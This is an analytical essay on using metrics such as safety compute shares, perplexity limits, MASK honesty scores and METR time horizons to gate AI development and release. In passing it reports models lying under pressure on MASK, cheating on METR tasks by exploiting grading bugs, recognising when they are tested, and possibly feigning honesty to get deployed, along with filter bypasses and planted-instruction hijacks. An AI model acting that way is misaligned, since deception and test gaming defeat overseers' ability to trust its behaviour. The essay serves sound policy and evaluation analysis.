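They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined each model's scores into a single ability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do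 worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising very capable models, using questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
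| GPQA | Progress on supervising very capable models, using hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and several safety benchmarks correlated with general ability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability and training compute.

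A company could easily relabel other AI research as safety research. GPQA, for example, was designed partly for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which is part of that benchmark, and most people read the rise as a gain in reasoning ability. Given the benchmark's purpose, a company could have counted the training behind that gain as safety research.

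How a metric is calculated can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1%.

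Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024, and the correlations may have changed. They also measured benchmarks, not research projects, so their results don't show that half of all safety research is mislabelled. A more truthful model can be safer in some ways even if it is truthful only because it knows more. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good. In 2026 AI Futures Project likewise judged that most research as a whole mixes safety and capability, but did not measure how much of each it contains.

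Ren and colleagues thought safetywashing happened because people trust work from well-known safety teams, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. Using a minimum share as the gate would add a much stronger motive, and managers would search every project for work they could call safety.

### Headcounts and totals

Counting people is easier than classifying experiments, but a staff ratio doesn't measure how much those people can do. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 members when managers were refusing its requests for chips, so a minimum number of safety staff would not have helped. Kahn's sources said that when co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Five sources said the problem grew worse after Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though another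 said it had existed from the start.

A headcount also doesn't measure skill. By August 2024, co-founder John Schulman and several safety researchers had left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). If the company had replaced each of them with a new graduate, the share of its staff working on safety would have stayed the same.

AI systems now do much of the work too. At Anthropic, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Suppose a company with OpenAI's ratio has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and uses all its agents to make models more capable. Safety gets 10% of the staff but only 2.4% of the combined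 days of work. An agent's day may not equal a person's, but a rule that ignored agents would miss most of the activity.

Any share can also rise without more safety work. For example, a company that uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capability research has a safety share of 6%. If it halves its capability research, the share rises to 11% and the company passes a 10% gate. If it instead doubles its safety work to 12 units but triples its capability research to 282, the share falls to 4% and the company fails.

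Someone who wants slower AI progress may have this in mind, since the first company is slowing down. AI Futures Project's minimums are designed to work this way. But raising the share by halting capability research leaves a model that the company has already trained as dangerous as it was before.

### One share for every model

Like annual spending, the share of staff, money or compute devoted to safety describes a company and is the same for all its models. A company that meets the minimum could therefore release a model that gives detailed help with hacking as well as one that refuses nearly all dangerous requests.

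A strict minimum could do harm by stopping a company that missed it from releasing a new version of a model that fixes a serious flaw. Customers would have to keep using the flawed version until the company had devoted more to safety. Lawmakers could make an exception for safer updates, but then someone would have to test each update and decide whether it was safer.

Much safety research also has no direct bearing on the next release. OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to work on systems that did not exist yet. Such research may be more valuable than another week of testing, but no one can judge the next model by how much the research cost. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

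Supporters of a minimum share can reply that it takes effect before the release decision. Once a company has a finished model and a launch date, it is too late to start inventing ways to control the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the hardest problems, so more effort may bring progress. AI Futures Project adds that some kinds of safety research need a lot of compute in advance.

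A legal minimum would also shift the burden of justification inside a company from safety researchers to managers. OpenAI's safety researchers had to ask for chips, and managers could refuse because another project seemed more urgent. Under the minimum, managers would have to find the chips or explain to an auditor why they had not. Companies would also worry less that spending on safety would make them fall behind competitors, who would have to spend the same share.

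AI Futures Project also thinks a minimum share would be harder to abuse than risk assessments. The same share would apply to every frontier company, so a hostile government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. A bribed official would also find it harder to hide a false compute record than a biased opinion about risk.

These are good reasons to try a minimum share, and the AI Futures Project recommends a trial at 5% to 20% of compute. But the share doesn't have to be a condition of release. A regulator could fine a company that falls short, or make it provide the missing compute the next quarter, and use separate tests to decide which models it can release.

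## Could developers agree on a limit set by prediction error?

Prediction error is specific to each model, unlike a company's safety budget, and it tends to fall as models become more capable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading developers use prediction error to set shared limits on how far they develop their models.

### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki set out the idea on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website. Developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. They would then agree on the next limit.

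Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a reasoning model's written working for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. He expects today's auditing methods to become less reliable as models improve, partly because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested or trained.

He thinks the need is urgent because AI may soon speed up research on pre-training. Researchers in this field have often missed simple ideas for years, so AI systems that are good at finding such ideas could produce many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with monitoring too, but probably not fast enough. OpenAI's prediction error already fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though AI contributed to the design of its latest models.

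The proposal came two months after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Reuters reported in *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Pachocki's plan and called for agreement on common limits.

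Such a limit would be a gate on development. A company can watch prediction error fall during a training run and stop the run before the error reaches the limit, months before it has to decide whether to release the model. A model that stayed within the limit could still be unsafe to release, for example because it had no safeguards against misuse, so the company would need another rule for release decisions.

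Pachocki gave no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not say how anyone would measure the milestone or verify that a company had reached it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). This second gap may be harder to fill. The limit would determine when a company had to stop training, but someone would have to judge whether a new monitoring method worked well enough for training to continue, and the companies waiting would have a strong interest in the answer.

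### From probabilities to a score

For each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p<sub>t</sub>

L is the log-perplexity, T is the number of tokens in the test text, and p<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position t. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and L is their average, 0.80.

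Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, which is about 2.2 in this example. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Prediction error also measures how well a model can compress text. A token takes fewer bits to store if the model gave it a higher probability, so a better predictor can shrink a text to a smaller file. Pachocki regards pre-training as building a very good compressor, and later training mostly as bringing out abilities the compressor already has.

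OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table shows the values in Pachocki's post and the abilities he connects with them. The middle column converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, e<sup>−L</sup>, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

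| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model and abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Recent models: major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
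| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Future models: further abilities that nobody has identified |

Typical probability differs by only ten percentage points between the original ChatGPT and models that can do research mathematics. A limit would therefore need precise measurement, since a difference of a few hundredths could separate models with very different abilities.

The last row of the table is Pachocki's extrapolation. He wants developers to have shared norms for testing such models and attacking their safety cases by the time anyone first uses one, but he does not propose 0.7 as the limit.

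### The same model with two scores

Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use.

To compare models with different tokenizers, one can divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens:

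bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × B)

B is the average number of bytes per token, and a byte is roughly one character of English text or code. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. For a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 and tokens that average 4 bytes, the result is 0.76 / (0.693 × 4), or about 0.27 bits per byte.

An equally good model with tokens of 3.5 bytes would also score 0.27 bits per byte, but its log-perplexity would be about 0.67. If developers had to stop training once log-perplexity fell below 0.7 (an invented figure), this model's developer would have had to stop, while the developer with 4-byte tokens could continue. With 5-byte tokens, the same quality would give a log-perplexity of 0.95, which looks worse than GPT-4. A shared limit in log-perplexity per token would reward companies for choosing longer tokens.

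Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly when they cooperate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data with permission, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman put the result in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access a special case and said that comparisons across the industry might need bits per byte and different test data.

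Measuring error in bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenizers, but the results still depend on the training and test data. OpenAI's models may have learned from code written in the same style as its test set, which would give them an advantage over an equally capable model from Google. Some texts are also much easier to predict than others, so 0.27 bits per byte on code and 0.27 on novels would mean very different things. Every company would have to test on the same material, and a neutral body would probably have to hold it.

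The blogger thinks different companies' numbers don't have to be comparable at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. That trend is enough for transparency, but a shared limit needs comparable values. Otherwise two companies could agree to the same number and stop at quite different levels of ability. Each company could instead measure progress from its own latest model, but then a company that was behind would have to stop at a lower level of ability than the leader.

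### An advantage over compute

A limit on prediction error could stay fixed as algorithms improve, whereas a compute cap would have to fall. If a better algorithm lowers a model's prediction error, it brings the model closer to the limit, so regulators wouldn't have to estimate how much more efficient training has become.

thezvi reports the personal view of Tenobrus, the pseudonym of a staff member at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Tenobrus was unsure whether perplexity was exactly the right measure for slowing AI development but considered it much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

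Prediction error also takes very little compute to measure. Running a model with 405 billion parameters over 10 million tokens of test text takes about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The developer can also estimate the final error early, since it usually follows a fairly smooth curve during pre-training.

Outsiders would have more trouble checking compliance with the limit. A company that wants to keep training has a reason to make its model look worse, which is easy to do. For example, it could mix each of the model's predictions with 10% random noise. The probability of each correct token would fall by about a tenth, and log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1 (−ln 0.9), so a model at 0.7 would appear to be at 0.8. An inspector who received only the probabilities might not notice, so inspectors would need to run the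 model themselves and confirm that it was the one the company was developing.

### What happens after pre-training

The most serious objection is that prediction error reflects only gains from pre-training. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 is probably an example.

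The blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar prediction error on OpenAI's own graph, even though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, and GPT-5.5 also have similar error. Thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, except for GPT-4.5, came from training after pre-training and from the move to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

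If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's prediction error of 0.91, developers could still have built something like GPT-5.2 without crossing it. If the limit was meant to hold abilities at roughly GPT-4's level until monitoring improved, it would have failed.

Some of the similarity may come from OpenAI's switch from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the graph may not correct for. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce longer tokens. If they were 5% longer (an invented figure), an unchanged model's measured error would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide a real improvement of the same size. A correction might show that pre-training improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the graph suggests, but it could not show the effect of reasoning training.

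Pachocki would presumably reply that later training can only bring out abilities that pre-training has given the model. On this view, GPT-4's base model already contained the beginnings of GPT-5.2's abilities, and a limit on the base model restricts what any later training can achieve. This is plausible, but nobody knew in 2023 how much later training could bring out. A limit on the base model would therefore need a large safety margin, and there is no agreed way to calculate one.

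A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to shift effort to later stages of training. A company whose prediction error had fallen to 0.71, with a limit of 0.7, could stop pre-training and use all its compute for reasoning training. It could also relabel some of its pre-training, since OpenAI concedes that new methods can blur the line between the phases. Pachocki wants the limits to include "other measurements" but did not specify them. They would have to cover reasoning and later training for the scheme to work.

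### Why 0.7 and not 0.8?

A developer would also need a reason to think that danger begins at a particular prediction error. Pachocki argues that new abilities have kept appearing as prediction error fell, but he admits that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted them.

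The pattern also doesn't prove that lower prediction error caused the new abilities. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, including their reasoning training, their tools and the compute they use to answer questions. thezvi accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the 0.76 model but asks how much of the gain came from the lower error. Researchers could test this by giving the same later training to several base models with different prediction errors, then comparing them with equal inference compute. If their mathematical ability rose sharply near 0.76, the case for a limit would be much stronger.

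Lower average error also needn't mean that the model gets more things right. Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. Two imaginary models show how this can happen:

- Model A gives the correct token a probability of 40% every time, and no other token gets as much. Its best guess is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.92.
- Model B gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten and 2% the tenth time. Its best guess is wrong a tenth of the time, but its log-perplexity is only 0.40.

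Model B scores much better because its confidence on the easy tokens outweighs its mistakes. Real models differ less than this, and a large drop in prediction error usually comes with higher accuracy. But whether a model meets a limit may depend on a difference of a few hundredths.

The average error may also barely change when a model improves greatly at the abilities regulators fear most. If a thousandth of the test text is about viruses and the model's error on that part falls by 0.5, a huge improvement, the average error falls by only 0.0005. OpenAI's test set is computer code, which probably makes it a better guide to hacking than to biology. A developer could build a specialised biological model that predicted code poorly and never came near the limit. Regulators could add separate test sets for biology and other dangerous fields, but each would need its own limit.

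### How close is the floor?

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and the best possible model could only give each name its correct probability. The lowest achievable error is the entropy of the data, and OpenAI says it doesn't know what that is for its test set.

The floor determines how big a step each reduction in error represents, because scaling laws usually apply to the part of the error above it. For a given floor, the exponent of −0.15 from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gives the extra compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.68 without better algorithms. Both floors in the table are invented.

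| Floor | Error above the floor at 0.76 | At 0.68 | Reduction | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 17% | 3.6 times as much |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% | About 100 times as much |

The same 0.08 fall in prediction error could be a routine upgrade or an enormous leap. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow near the floor, while smaller reductions in error bring larger jumps in ability. So if developers spaced their limits evenly, such as at 0.75, 0.7 and 0.65, the later steps could allow much more dangerous increases in ability than the earlier ones. Researchers can estimate a floor by fitting a curve to many training runs, but the estimate would change with new results.

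The small test set adds to the uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could come from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, and adds that OpenAI has admitted its held-out data is small.

Suppose the test set contains 100 files, and a model's error varies between files with a standard deviation of 0.3 (both figures are invented). The average error would then have a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03 and a 95% range of about ±0.06, which is most of the 0.08 gap between 0.76 and 0.68. With 10,000 files, the range would shrink to about ±0.006.

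Comparisons between models are more reliable than this suggests, because a file that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others too. A small test set is therefore a modest problem for OpenAI's trend but a larger one for a fixed limit, which depends on the error value itself. A small test set is also the easiest of these problems to fix.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and one of its founders, presents Anthropic's own curve of prediction error over time, which falls as OpenAI's does. Alongside it, he presents a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

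Kaplan calls prediction error an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He is less convinced that it would work as the basis for a limit, and says a complete scheme would have to make up for its drawbacks. He also stresses that prediction error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. His aim, which is close to Pachocki's, is to avoid AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight.

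Anthropic replied sooner than some had expected. It had recently sold shares to the public, and American securities law restricts what a company says in the weeks after such a sale. The blogger thezvi had thought Anthropic would probably have to wait until 14 December. He also worried that investors might ask why the figures weren't in the company's prospectus and challenge every choice behind them. A listed company that adopts a shared limit would face such questions regularly, because reaching the limit could delay its next product and lower its share price.

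The prospectus also states that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to the same post. In a follow-up essay, Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might overtake the companies that paused, thezvi reports. A limit that applies until researchers reach a milestone is a conditional pause. Nobody can predict how long it would last, because the milestone depends on a monitoring method that does not exist yet.

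Two of the leading companies and Microsoft have published some figures, but they are far from an agreement. A shared limit would also need Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, and any company that stayed out could gain customers while the others waited. Altman hopes to use the White House Accord to discuss perplexity, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

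### Would a shared limit break antitrust law?

Developers who agree not to build better models may be breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically, and for most other agreements they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A limit on prediction error would leave companies free to set their own prices and sell as much as they liked, but it would stop them from competing to build a more capable model. Customers could sue for three times any losses they could prove the agreement caused.

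The companies would argue that the limit protects the public, but American courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who said that racing one another was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

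European competition law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. An AI limit would have a better purpose, since the car makers had agreed to do less for public health. But the case shows that companies can break competition law by agreeing to hold back technical development, even without discussing prices.

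White House support would not settle whether such an agreement was legal. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or informal approval did not make a price-fixing scheme legal. AI developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits.

Developers would take less legal risk by agreeing on how to measure prediction error than by agreeing on a limit. Companies often develop technical standards together, and courts usually examine a standard's effects before ruling against it. Developers could share a test set, a rule for converting prediction error to bits per byte and a procedure for inspectors, and each company would still decide what to do with the result.

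Each company could announce its own limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as something that labs could adopt individually. A decision that a company makes alone is not an agreement with its competitors, although a court might infer one if several companies announced the same limit after discussing it in private. The drawback of separate limits is that a company could drop its own whenever a rival pulled ahead.

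A law would be firmer than a voluntary agreement and would also cover developers that refused to sign one. Companies can generally lobby for a law together without breaking antitrust rules, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. But lawmakers would have to choose the first limit, the test data and the milestone, all of which Pachocki left for the industry to work out.

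## What happens when a benchmark score is the gate?

A benchmark tests what a finished model does, so its score can reflect the reasoning training that log-perplexity leaves out. Most developers treat benchmark scores as one kind of evidence among many. Elon Musk's xAI came closest to using them as a gate. From August 2025 until June 2026, its safety framework set two numerical limits for deployment.

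### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published the limits on 20 August in its *Risk Management Framework*, calling them "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- A model must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public benchmark of honesty.

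The limit on restricted questions addresses misuse. The limit on lying addresses loss of control, because xAI thinks a tendency to deceive may make AI systems harder to control. xAI did not explain its choice of 5% and 50% where it set the limits.

The Future of Life Institute compared the leading companies' frameworks and found that xAI's limits were not tied to particular threats or safeguards. Other companies mostly described their thresholds in words. Meta, for example, would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that enabled a catastrophe that would otherwise be impossible. But xAI was not the only company that left unclear how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies they assessed less than 25% for defining this.

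### How MASK measures lying

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, testers go through three steps:

1. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer.
2. They ask about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
3. They compare the answers. If the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure, they count a lie.

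In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but says no when it has nothing to sell.

Refusals and evasions don't count as lies. Grok 2, an early xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%. On the other 23%, it did something else, such as dodging the question. So a dishonesty rate of 49% doesn't mean the model was honest 51% of the time, and a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score.

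*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected to the limit mainly on the grounds that MASK tests whether a model will lie to be helpful in a role someone has given it, which has little to do with whether the model pursues goals of its own. A model with secret goals could behave honestly in tests so that the company would deploy it. The post also argued that 50% would be far too high even if MASK measured the right thing, and that the score would mean less once xAI trained its models to improve it.

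These are strong objections to MASK as a test for loss of control. It may still be useful for a narrower purpose, since people who rely on a chatbot have good reason to care whether it lies to them under pressure.

### What xAI's models scored

xAI reported the scores in the table, except those for Grok 4 Fast, which come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page about the model on Microsoft's cloud service.

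| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27%, on a modified version of MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | No score | Unknown |

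xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, about a week after it published the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company argued that the score was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks. These may be good reasons, but as AI Lab Watch pointed out, the limit had no exceptions for a model's purpose or ability. xAI had set a gate and then overruled it almost at once.

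Whether Grok 4 Fast met the limit depended on whether it reasoned before answering. Reasoning made Grok 4 Fast more honest and Grok 4.1 slightly less honest, and the limit did not specify which setting counted.

According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company could not run MASK on the multi-agent version because the test replaces instructions that the agents need. A strict rule requiring a MASK score for release would have blocked that version because it had no score.

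A better MASK score also didn't mean that a model was safer in other ways. Grok 4.20 did much better on MASK than Grok 4.1 with reasoning, but its failure rate on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks such as fraud, rose from 14% to 30%. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack the model, rose from 5% to 33%. Changes in how xAI ran the tests may explain some of these differences. Still, Grok 4.20 would have counted as a clear improvement under a gate that used MASK alone.

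Similarly, xAI did not specify whether its limit on restricted questions applied when users tried to get around the safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter on users' requests missed 3% of restricted biology requests when they were made directly and 20% when they included an attack on the filter. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The filter would therefore meet a 5% limit only on direct requests. The model itself may refuse some of the requests the filter misses, so the true answer rates could be lower.

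xAI also disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that, because of an error, its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts. By then the models were already public.

### The limits disappear

xAI (2025) repeated both limits in December, in a new framework that it wrote to comply with California's law. They were gone from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. Under that version, xAI (2026) releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company still tests for lying. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists results on a version called MASK-Rectified, as does xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 result five days after it first published the card.

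The new rule may lead to better decisions, because xAI can now consider evidence that MASK misses. But it is much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could see that 71.9% was more than 50%, and critics pointed it out within days. If xAI makes a similar exception under the new rule, it may go unnoticed outside the company.

### Why a score is closer to danger

Even a poor benchmark has the advantage of being based on the model's attempts at a task, unlike a count of training compute or testing hours. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks on known software flaws. A regulator worried about hacking learns more from that score than from the number of operations xAI used in training.

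A good test can also detect gains from distillation, reasoning training and better tools, which compute thresholds tend to miss. Like a limit on prediction error, a limit on ability can stay fixed as training becomes more efficient.

But testers need to know whether a low score means the model can't do a task or won't. xAI also lists a CyberGym score of 0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which refused every task. xAI had tested Grok 4.5 without its usual safeguards. Opus 4.8 would easily have passed a gate that set a maximum hacking score, although it might be very capable at hacking if an attacker got around its refusals.

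Someone also has to decide which score is dangerous. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5%, whereas human experts had scored about 22%. xAI still described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold". The score and the description may be consistent, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. xAI also noted that the human scores probably underestimate experts who know the particular subject well. But if a model can score about three times as high as experts and still be considered acceptable, it is hard to see how a regulator could set a threshold from the test alone.

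### Measuring ability in hours

METR developed a more general measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The model may work much faster, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that it works for 40 hours.

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate:

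p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and k is 1 (both figures are invented). It would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and still complete 20% of 160-hour tasks. A model that fails four times out of five might be useless to a company but still useful to a criminal with many targets.

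A score in hours is easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam. A regulator could plausibly connect it to a threat, for example by estimating how many hours a skilled team would need to plan an attack on a power grid. The link is weaker for biological weapons because software tasks don't test laboratory skills.

In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model can cheat by, for example, exploiting a bug in the program that marks its work.

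In this hypothetical example, the result depends on the scoring rule. A model makes 100 attempts at 40-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 20.

| How testers score cheating | Success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 27 hours | 18 hours |
| They discard the attempt | 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| As success | 60% | 60 hours | 90 hours |

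When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, as it does when k is 0.5, a modest change in that rate shifts the horizon substantially.

Suppose a law banned the release of models with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass with a horizon of 11.3 hours and fail with one of 71 or 270. The model and its answers would be the same in every case, so the scoring rule alone would decide whether OpenAI could release it.

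None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly. It also gives a model that cheats more a lower horizon, which perversely makes the model easier to release if the gate is a ceiling on ability. For a safety decision, the cheating itself may matter more than the number of hours.

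### Hard tests don't stay hard

METR had already warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A 40-hour limit would therefore have been outside the range METR could measure well.

Other tests have run out of difficulty even faster:

- **ARC-AGI-3** consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.
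- **FrontierMath Tier 4** is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize regards the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies. A regulator might prefer the higher one, since it better reflects what people could do with the model. If a rule barred the release of models scoring above 80%, the choice of software would determine whether GPT-6 Astra could be released.

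Once a test is saturated, a maximum allowed score on it blocks every new frontier model, including the harmless ones, and a regulator has to find a harder test and choose a new limit. Converting the old limit is difficult even when the new test is a revision of the old one. In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models' time horizons on two versions of METR's task set. He estimated that a tenfold difference between two models' horizons on the old version corresponded to about a 16-fold difference on the new one, with a plausible range of 10.5 to 24.5.

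A regulator therefore couldn't multiply an old limit by a fixed factor and expect the new limit to be equally strict. Seven models are too few to be confident about the conversion. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% distortion reliably. His sample of 62 models included 35 whose weights anyone can download, and none of those had a published METR time horizon. A gate based on the time horizon couldn't have been applied to them until somebody tested them.

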